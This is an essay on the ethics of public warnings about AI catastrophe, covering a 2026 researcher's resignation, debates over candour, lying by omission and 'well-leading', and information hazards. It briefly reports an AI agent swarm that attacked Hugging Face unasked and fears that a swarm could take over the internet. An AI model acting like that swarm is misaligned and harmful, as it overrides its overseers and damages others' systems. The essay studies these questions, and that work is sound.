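# Honesty, manipulation and dangerous information in public warnings about AI catastrophe

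## Who warns the public about AI catastrophe, and what is disputed

Many people who build artificial intelligence, study it or campaign about it believe that it could cause a catastrophe, ranging from a crippling cyberattack to human extinction. An AI risk communicator is anyone who addresses the public about that possibility, such as a researcher, company leader, campaigner, video creator or journalist. They must decide how much to simplify, how much to appeal to fear, what to disclose about their money and aims, and which technical details to withhold. They disagree about all of these choices, and some of their critics doubt that the warnings are honest. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026.

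### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked there, and before that at its rival OpenAI, on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human ability and builds its own successors) and "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes a later post in which Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving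 what models can do.

By September 13 the first post had 169 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our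 lives'* (2026) that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, announced that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

Paddo attributes the reach to colleagues, who voiced agreement after this resignation but had stayed silent after earlier ones. That is probably only part of the explanation. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, and no comparable political reaction followed. Lichtenberg instead points to public opinion, which had turned against data centres during the year. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also cites the "availability cascade", a term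 used by the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep encountering it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence that Coxon is right or wrong.

Anthropic's chief executive joined in four days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

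1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agree on the danger but much less on the remedy, since Amodei writes in his essay that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

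Journalists complained that Coxon had given them nothing to check. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that he named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no occasion on which executives had ignored a warning sign. She expected his warning to cause more anxiety than change. Gizmodo reported that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. The writer Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by the colleagues' agreement than by the resignation. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon sincere but argued that nobody has proof that self-improving AI leads where these researchers say it does. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-enabled attacks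 on infrastructure are well worth discussing.

There was a more political backlash at the same time. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world are "a HOAX". Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* and sorted those of several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work) a "doomer cult". Each line spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political action groups or the White House, though some had no known ties. Johnston openly opposes the backlash. He also found his accounts by searching for the attacks, so his data show when the surge happened and who took part, but not how much of the public's wider scepticism the industry produced.

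The critics made the same accusation in reverse. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting him, and three AI-policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes of its posting. Both paddo and Lambert read this as ordinary press work. The outlet Pirate Wires made the more serious claim that a public-relations firm with prominent AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was working with no outside organisation. That claim, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, rests on unnamed sources and remains unconfirmed.

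### What the speakers stand to gain or lose

Coxon's finances are unusually well documented. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, and told the reporter that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if improving models were banned, so his known financial interests conflict with his message. He did gain attention, and a round of interviews that few 27-year-old engineers get. Researchers who stay, like Hubinger, draw a salary from the work they call dangerous, and they risk their standing with their employer when they say so.

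Company leaders have incentives both for and against warning about AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public on talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei writes that he has been accused of hype and of "regulatory capture" (using regulation to protect one's own business) for warning about AI. He also argues that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, which a reader may take as reassurance or as a motive.

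Campaigners depend on donors, and their funding and influence grow when the public worries. Johnston, who is on their side, concedes that many well-funded groups are trying hard to draw public attention to AI risk. Video creators and podcasters depend on their audiences, and some also take money from campaigns. Journalists need readers, and "fear sells", as Lambert puts it, though reporters who pass on a baseless alarm damage their own reputation. The critics also have interests at stake. Johnston lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds political groups opposed to AI regulation, among those pushing the backlash. Lambert acknowledges that as a supporter of open models, which anyone can download and run, he feels exposed to the restrictions a scare could bring.

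A speaker's stake in an issue is a reason to check what they say, but it does not show that the statement is false or that the speaker disbelieves it.

### Ways of falling short of honesty

Disputes over these warnings often turn on the word "dishonest", which people apply to quite different acts. Five terms keep them apart.

- *Lying* is asserting what one believes false in order to be believed. Example: a company leader who thinks that a model could break out of its test environment tells reporters that it cannot.
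- *Misleading by omission* is leaving out what one believes so that the audience predictably forms a false belief, without asserting a falsehood. Example: a company announces that its model passed every safety test and does not mention its own view that the model knew it was being tested.
- An *overclaim* is a statement stronger than the speaker's evidence supports. Example: a video creator who has read about one staged experiment tells viewers that AI systems now refuse to be switched off.
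- *Candour* is volunteering one's real view of the danger and of the remedy, which asks more than not lying. Example: a researcher whom a journalist has asked only about job losses adds that she fears extinction and wants the largest training runs stopped.
- A *proxy message* is a more acceptable concern that a speaker puts forward in place of the one that actually moves him. Example: a campaigner who fears extinction asks a town to oppose a data centre because of electricity bills.

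An overclaim may be perfectly sincere, and a proxy message may be true in every word.

Coxon's thread shows that applying these terms to real sentences soon requires judgement. He wrote that he had spent three years doing pretraining research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". That is literally correct, but only four months of it were at Anthropic. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story said he quit in alarm at what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", so at least one headline writer misunderstood. Whether Coxon misled by omission depends on whether he should have foreseen that misunderstanding when writing a post of a few lines, and reasonable people will differ.

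Claims can also become overstated when people repeat a warning. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which most readers took to mean about 2030. Hubinger called him correct, but his own estimate of more than 10% covered the next ten years, to about 2036. The summary of paddo's post then gives Hubinger's estimate of extinction as over 10% "this decade", a stronger claim than he made. Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" also leaves unclear how many of them hold this belief. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading companies hold such views but is not sure they are a majority.

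Coxon's complaint about his former bosses concerns candour. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces a post in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he reports them correctly, those executives withheld their real view, but by the definitions above they need not have lied. He names nobody, so an outsider cannot check his account. In his reply, Hubinger confirms that people at Anthropic hold the fear, but not that executives hide it.

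### The positions

*Persuasion* is trying to change what someone believes or does, whether honestly or not. *Manipulation* is influence that works through a fault in the hearer's reasoning, feeling or awareness, though philosophers disagree about which fault matters.

There are roughly four positions on honesty in public warnings. Some people want communicators to *say it plainly*. They think anyone who expects a catastrophe should state the danger and the remedy as they see them, including the parts that sound extreme. Others would *choose what works*. They think the purpose of speaking is to reduce the danger, so speakers should choose the things they can truthfully say that a given audience will listen to and act on. Most Americans are already hostile to data centres and few are used to thinking about superintelligence, so the two approaches can lead to very different speeches. But they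 can also lead to the same one, since Coxon's thread was blunt and spread further than any earlier AI warning.

A third group would *inform only*. They think an expert should lay out the evidence, the uncertainty and the disagreement among specialists, and let the audience decide whether to be alarmed and what to demand of politicians. A fourth group thinks *the warnings themselves mislead*, however carefully they are worded, because they rest on a picture of AI that is wrong or self-serving. Members of this group have little else in common. They include a president who speaks of a hoax, commentators on the left who see the warnings as industry marketing, and researchers who accept many of the risks but reject the talk of extinction.

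Whether public warnings should include dangerous detail is a separate dispute from whether they are honest. An *information hazard* is a risk from spreading true information, such as a working method for breaking into a power grid. Coxon's critics asked for evidence. Much of what Forlini wanted, such as emails that show executives brushing off a warning, would not help an attacker, but an exact account of how a swarm of agents broke into another company's systems might. Warnings are hard to verify without such detail, but publishing it may teach somebody the method. Amodei's essay links to a redacted version of a risk report from August 2026, and readers of any redacted document have trouble telling whether a passage was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

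## The case for saying plainly what one believes

Coxon complained that AI executives sound calmer in the press than in private. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the London AI company Conjecture, had already made much the same complaint about AI safety researchers, in harsher words. They posted *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where many of those researchers argue, and several of the people they accused replied in the comments.

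### Why Leahy and Alfour call silence a lie

Leahy and Alfour begin with reasoning they had heard from too many people. According to this reasoning, stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work) would be wonderful, but nobody will do it, so a campaigner should ask for something achievable. If he admits that he really wants a full stop, politicians will take his achievable request less seriously. So he keeps quiet about wanting a full stop, while taking care never to say anything false.

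Leahy and Alfour answer that this silence predictably misleads. Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if its safeguards fall behind. Many safety researchers praised these policies in 2023. Leahy and Alfour believed that many of the same researchers privately thought all AGI progress should stop, and that continuing carried a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. A politician who heard only the praise would conclude that the experts had found an acceptable way to continue. Because the researchers could foresee that mistake, Leahy and Alfour call their silence lying, whatever the intention, though the more usual term is misleading by omission.

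Leahy and Alfour also think the silence isolates anyone who does speak. People had told them many times that most of the safety community disagreed with them. Amodei had used responsible scaling to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, described its own proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Alfour say that companies racing to build AGI then used this framing against them.

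Leahy and Alfour argue that the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme, consists largely of what respected people are willing to say. Cautious experts who treat it as a fact about other people, and defer to it, are therefore holding it in place: "YOU ARE the Overton window." Eli Tyre, who agreed with most of their argument, commented that a risk of extinction above 10% sounds much less strange coming from 50 people at well-known institutions than from one man with a reputation as a crank.

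Leahy and Alfour argue that a person should be honest even if, as far as he can tell, honesty makes catastrophe more likely. They present this as following moral rules rather than calculating consequences. But most of the reasons they give are about consequences: lies injure allies whom the liar never sees, junior staff copy their leaders, and a movement that states its real goal can coordinate on it. If these reasons are right, people underestimate the harm that silence does, but they still do not know what to do when silence really would save lives, which is the harder question about catastrophic stakes.

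### The replies

Much of the criticism was about the word "lie". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Daniel objected to Leahy and Alfour's post, saying that most people would call such silence misleading, or at worst a "lie by omission". He thought the stronger word left their opponents defending something that already sounded indefensible. Daniel Filan pointed out on LessWrong that he takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it, so people presumably believe he doesn't, yet nobody would call him a liar for that.

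Daniel's other objection is more important. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because $15 could pass. That is honest unless she hides her preference for $20 elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher may think that a wiser world would stop building AGI, but that responsible scaling is the best policy available in this one.

This is right about policy, but it answers only part of the complaint. Leahy and Alfour objected to people who talk a lot about their second choice and almost never about their first. Whether that misleads depends on what the listener thinks the speaker is doing. Most people expect a wage campaigner to bargain, so few will mistake $15 for her ideal. But a senator who asks a scientist what to do about AI probably expects an assessment, and may mistake a negotiating position for one. In the same discussion, Joe Collman suggested a simple remedy,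 which was for organisations to state both their ideal policy and the one they are currently pushing for.

Other critics said they did not hold the belief they were accused of hiding. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that Leahy and Alfour had conflated a pause in training larger models, which he doubted would be useful, with a halt to all progress in hardware and algorithms, which would help more but be extremely hard to arrange. He put the overall chance of doom at roughly 35%, and thought that a regulator who enforced good scaling policies could bring it below 5%. On that view, people can favour responsible scaling on its merits rather than as a timid substitute for a stop. Greenblatt still agreed that AI companies and other organisations should state their views on the danger clearly.

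Christiano, whose silence Leahy and Alfour had called the "loudest", replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and would probably need clearer evidence of danger. Around that time, a group called Control AI had hired a truck to circle Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. He had evidently been candid about the danger, but Leahy and Alfour also wanted him to say what should be done about it.

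That truck raised a question about the accusers' own openness. Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked for Christiano's organisation, noted that Control AI had been campaigning anonymously against responsible scaling policies, and asked Leahy and Alfour to say whether they were connected to it. By then, Control AI's website had been changed to name Andrea Miotti, of Conjecture, as director. Some respectable people, including Filan, defend anonymous political speech, but it is awkward to campaign anonymously while demanding that everyone else say openly what they think.

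Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon in 2026, agreed in 2023 that people should say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but not that they should call for a pause, because he thought a generic pause would be bad policy. He argued that scientists helped the climate cause by saying that warming was real, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy damaged it. He also volunteered that if he had a magic button that would stop all AGI progress for 50 years, he would press it. Leahy and Alfour had asked for almost exactly that kind of statement, and Hubinger made it without endorsing any bill.

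### Being asked directly

Tyre proposed a test for lying that many people will find natural. He had recently spoken to people in AI policy work and thought most of them feared an AI takeover most. They talked instead about AI-designed bioweapons, a risk they also believed in and found easier to defend. Tyre did not count that as lying, since people in politics leave out much of what they think. He would count it as lying if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they made the risk sound smaller than they believed it was.

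Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave an example from a US Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters mentioned "various catastrophic projections" and asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, answered "I don't know" and then recommended audits and controls on computing supply chains. Habryka thought this a poor summary of what Matheny believed. Arthur Conmy took the question to be about timing, to which "I don't know" is a reasonable answer. Ben Pace noted that Matheny had not challenged two earlier witnesses who played down apocalyptic risks, and called this hiding rather than lying. They could not settle the matter because they were all guessing at Matheny's private opinion.

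Policy workers are cautious for a reason that Tyre took seriously. If enthusiastic amateurs take a good proposal to congressional staff and make fools of themselves, an experienced group that brings a similar proposal six months later may find that the staff already associate it with the amateurs. Established advocates therefore worry about newcomers who speak too freely, and Tyre suspected that they press one another to reveal less. He had also heard, second-hand, of someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to a fear of superintelligence. If such stories are typical, people who speak plainly risk their standing, partly because others stay silent.

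Olivia Jimenez once held a view close to Leahy and Alfour's, but grew more sympathetic to people who work with government after she moved to Washington. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue with Habryka, she says the words "lying" and "cowardice" feel wrong to her. She still thinks her colleagues systematically mislead people about how worried they are, partly through their choice of topics and partly through tone. If a frightened speaker says calmly that AI has immense potential but also immense risks, a listener would probably not guess that he is frightened, which Jimenez calls a missing mood.

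Alfour answered the complaints about vocabulary in a follow-up post. He uses "lie" for any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, and "liar" for someone who does this as a pattern. He thinks lying in this sense can be justified, as punching someone can be in self-defence. He would let public figures lie about their private lives, but wants much stricter standards when the subject is human extinction. If a job requires someone to mislead, he considers that a strong sign that the person should leave. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk (Fortune, 2026).

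Alfour's reply makes his position consistent, but under his definition a person can lie by accident, or while sincerely repeating what their colleagues believe. Most people who hear the word "liar" will assume intent, as Alfour can foresee, so by his own standard he should probably have chosen another word.

### Soares's test, and its critics

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. He relies less on duty than on the claim that plain speech works. Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest warning from other guests was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence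 might start wiping everyone out within three years.

Soares asks whether a speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue", including how dire the speaker thinks it is. The test does not require speakers to frighten people as much as possible, and they can pass it while politely telling a senator that he is free to disagree. Soares gave examples under the post, which are paraphrased here side by side.

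| Names the core issue | Avoids it, if the speaker thinks the danger is large |
|---|---|
| The race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity should not be running it. | We can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. |
| I do not mean a tiny risk. I think this is what is most likely to kill you. | Even if you think the chance is very small, the consequences are so huge that it is worth attention. |
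| Nobody should be allowed to race, and ideally all AI companies would shut down, but I am building it because I think I will do it better than the next person. | In unlikely but extreme cases these companies endanger civilisation, and they should manage those tail risks. |

The condition in the right-hand heading matters because a biologist who fears engineered pandemics more than superintelligence can honestly say the first sentence in that column. Applying the test to a transcript therefore requires knowing what the speaker thinks. One reader also noticed that most of the left-hand sentences begin with "I", which leaves the listener free to disagree, whereas "we can all agree" presses him to go along.

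Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, disliked a different piece of Soares's advice, that people should share their concerns as if these were obvious and sensible. Shlegeris thinks it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience does not find it obvious. Listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is an ideologue, and it becomes harder for them to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff.

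Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He was concerned about people who are torn between a 25% and a 90% chance of disaster and sound so unsure that an official never learns they think the whole enterprise is reckless at either figure. Another commenter, arguing from the lower figure, said that if the danger is that uncertain, a badly designed stop could leave the world worse off, so he could not honestly announce "this is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop he meant. He compared this to Iranians who said the same about the Shah and were in a sense correct. Shlegeris's point seems right, and Soares can accept it without giving up much of his own position, because a speaker can state an alarming belief without hedging and still make clear that most people in the room do not share it.

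### What the California bill and the book can prove

Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who were helping to draft it to be explicit about extinction and to write rules that could prevent it, but they did not. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

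One of those friends concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite. He pointed out that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about regulation as a burden in the race with China or as a gift to established companies, and had not understood that anyone was worried about extinction. They had little reason to, since people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report, so the request looked "fishy".

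The veto fits both the theory that the bill was too strong and the theory that it was too timid to make sense. Only a second bill, blunter or milder, put to the same governor could have distinguished between them. Soares acknowledges that the episode did not favor either view.

The two sides also judged success differently. Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares had no firm answer. He recalls saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation, though he admits that this memory may be hindsight. Someone who wants a law this year and someone who wants politicians to understand the danger can reasonably judge the same veto differently.

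Soares turned for better evidence to the endorsements that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky received before publishing their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two men approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with only a remote connection to them, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. The friend from SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what Washington would accept, but cautioned that courage working in 2025 does not show it would have worked in 2023.

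Soares is open about how he gathered this evidence. Famous people he emailed cold rarely replied, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and his table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out an overall success rate. There was also no gentler book to compare it with. The post asks readers to pre-order, which gave him a reason to describe the response warmly. A commenter apparently involved with the book replied that the names would be surprising even if the authors had picked only the best ones. That is fair, and the names show that some eminent people will publicly endorse a blunt warning. But the dispute was about how elected officials would react. Several praised the book privately, while no member of Congress had yet endorsed it in public, which fits the friend's view at least as well as Soares's.

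### A rule about when one would lie

Seven years earlier, Soares's co-author Yudkowsky (2018) had tried to make the duty of honesty more exact in *Meta-Honesty*. He starts from a rule he had long followed, never to say anything literally false, and finds two faults in it. The rule favours people who can quickly think of evasive but true answers, such as replying "Getting along" to "How are you?" when they feel dreadful. He would also break it, since he would certainly lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic. Refusing to confirm or deny anything would not help there, because a refusal protects a secret only if the speaker also refuses when he has nothing to hide.

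Yudkowsky's replacement requires a person to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person ordinarily is, and to answer with complete honesty when sincerely asked in what circumstances they would lie. Suppose a friend asks Yudkowsky what he did last night and he says he stayed at home. The friend can rule out a secret date, because Yudkowsky has said he would decline to answer rather than lie about one, but not that he was hiding someone from an unjust arrest, which he has said he would lie about. Questioners must not use such hypotheticals to uncover the actual secret.

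Yudkowsky insists, in capital letters, that this does not mean people may lie as long as they are honest about lying. The speaker must be willing to defend each exception in public, even to someone who has never heard of the code. He also doubts whether the idea is safe to spread, since people may remember that exceptions are allowed and forget the first half of the rule. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, values the idea because it lets people find out which lies others would tell before they need to rely on them.

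The rule leaves a gap for public warnings because it covers only false statements, while the dispute over Leahy and Alfour's post was about true statements and silence. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), a reply to Yudkowsky, adds that "literally false" is a loose standard anyway because ordinary words are so ambiguous. Yudkowsky cites seven experiments with 3,883 participants, in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a well-meant lie, while listeners often thought the reverse. The experiments did not concern AI, but they suggest that communicators who say only true things may still be judged unethical for what they leave out.

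Asking the same kind of question about omissions can close the gap. A policy researcher could publish a note saying that she discusses only the bill at hand in meetings with legislators, that she thinks extinction is the larger danger, and that she will say so whenever anyone asks. Legislators would then know how to interpret her silence. She would keep most of her freedom to choose a topic and would have no reason to fear Tyre's point-blank question.

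### The same people in 2026

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) repeats that it is dishonest to work at an AI policy organisation, believe in extinction risk and not make that belief abundantly clear. He now also claims that being open about it gets results. ControlAI, where he devised the current campaign, had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 had backed its call for binding regulation of superintelligence. Experts had told the group that politicians would not be receptive to such a message.

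A sceptical reader counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. He looked up five of them and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. The campaign does show that a blunt request can win signatures, which some experts had doubted, but a politician risks little by signing. Habryka guessed that the real motive for ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes had been to slow AI down. If so, a group that demands candour had used one issue as a proxy for another. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and asked Habryka for his evidence.

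After Coxon's resignation, Soares (2026) wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that a weaker form of his own view had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. This weaker view is that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to superintelligence. His evidence is a week of alarmed statements by company employees, which is much weaker than a survey. He does seem to believe what he says. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

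Christiano has become much more alarmed in public. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had written in 2023 that slowing down would need clearer evidence of risk. Speaking more strongly now that he sees more danger does not show that he was hiding his views before, though Leahy and Alfour could say that he has finally broken his silence.

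In 2023 Leahy and Alfour imagined how honesty might spread: two respected organisations would say that all AGI progress should stop, safety staff inside the companies would echo them, and company leaders would follow. Something faintly similar happened in 2026. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, says about 1,337 employees signed that summer's open letter, including senior people from all the major Western companies. But the letter asked only for pacing, which is well short of the halt that Leahy and Alfour wanted employees to call for. It is also hard to say how much the advocates of candour contributed. Shlegeris had argued in 2025 that the Overton window was moving almost entirely because AI was becoming more capable, while Soares gave some of the credit to people who had spent years speaking bluntly to Congress. When Cruz voiced alarm in September 2026, both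 Coxon's thread and the Hugging Face attack may have influenced him.

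## The case for choosing the message that works

A generation ago, climate scientists faced the choice that now divides AI researchers. One of them described it more carefully than Leahy and Alfour's opponents usually have, and his account is a good starting point for defending the practice of choosing words for their effect.

### Schneider's double bind

In the summer of 1988 the United States suffered heat, drought and fires, and reporters asked whether the greenhouse effect was to blame. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, had long argued that carbon dioxide would change the climate, and he was pleased that the public was finally listening. But most of the coverage established the connection only by repeating it. In an editorial that year, *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider worried that after one cold, wet summer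 the public could lose interest and scientists could lose some of their credibility. A 20-second television spot might reach 50 million people, but it left no time for caveats. Scientists who refused to appear would leave the job to others, who might explain the science less well.

He returned to the problem in an interview with *Discover* magazine in 1989. As scientists, he said, he and his colleagues promise to tell the whole truth, including all the doubts. As human beings, they want to prevent a disaster, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. So they have to offer "scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements, and make little mention of any doubts". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

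People who quote the passage against Schneider usually leave out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in the newsletter *APS News*, attributing to him a sentence he had never said: "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied there that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. The 1988 editorial supports him, since it makes the same complaint. Still, in the interview Schneider did say that scientists "have to" play down their doubts, and someone who read only that could fairly wonder how far he meant them to go.

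Schneider had two practical remedies. One was to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. The other was to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. For example, he compared a region's summer to a throw of dice, with greenhouse gases replacing some of the cold faces with warm ones. One hot summer cannot show that the dice are loaded, but waiting for enough throws to be sure means living with more warming. The metaphor is short enough for a television interview and accurate enough that a climatologist would not need to retract any of it.

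Schneider also thought that anyone who promotes a view of what should be done must first admit the values behind it. Scientists can say what might happen and how likely it is, but deciding what to do about it is a value judgement, and he wanted them to tell their audiences that.

### When openness misleads

Stephen John went much further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denying that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) sets out his reasoning before arguing against it. On John's account, someone who accepts a scientific claim assumes that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to assert only what meets their standards, and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. People who reject climate science mostly grant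 the second assumption and doubt the first.

According to John, many people judge whether science is working by a false picture of it. They may think, for example, that good scientists never cling stubbornly to a theory, though a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until the evidence comes in. If they see how scientists really work, they may conclude that something is wrong. In 2009 private emails between climate scientists became public, and one mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, notes that on closer inspection the emails showed nothing like fraud. Most of the controversy came from outsiders who misread the way scientists talk to each other about their work.

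John argues similarly that if the public takes a hedged forecast as a sign of incompetence, a forecast more precise than the evidence supports may leave people with truer beliefs. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He still treats honesty as the default and would forbid "wishful speaking", presumably the spoken equivalent of wishful thinking.

The same trouble could arise with AI. Most people probably assume that engineers understand what they build, so a researcher who admits that nobody fully understands how a language model reaches its answers may sound like a bad engineer, even though what she says is true of the whole field. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, listeners may suppose that somebody calculated the figure. To be understood, she has to consider what her audience already believes, and no rule of honesty should forbid that.

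John's remedy is harder to accept than his diagnosis. A scientist who knowingly gives a falsely precise figure is at least overclaiming and may be lying, so well-leading goes beyond choosing among true statements. Moore adds that well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker, and that telling them what he is doing ruins the effect. Many people who hear warnings about AI start out suspicious, and one exposed exaggeration would confirm their suspicion.

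John's argument also needs experts who agree. The statistician Keith O'Rourke (2018), in *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, thinks the model suits claims that scientists want to pass on after reaching a consensus, but suits open research badly. Climate scientists had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to speak for them, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so a speaker who "well-leads" the public about it is leading people to his own opinion.

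Researchers also disagree about whether openness reduces trust. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, conclude that it does not. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, but it proposes teaching the public that science is fallible as the remedy. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position as paternalistic.

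Moore suggests an alternative that involves no deception. Few people judge experts directly. Most rely on trusted go-betweens who have looked more closely, as many people affected by AIDS relied on the activist group ACT UP to check how scientists ran drug trials. An AI researcher could explain all her doubts to a union's technology officer or a parliamentary committee, and let them decide what their members need to hear.

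### Two ideas of what works

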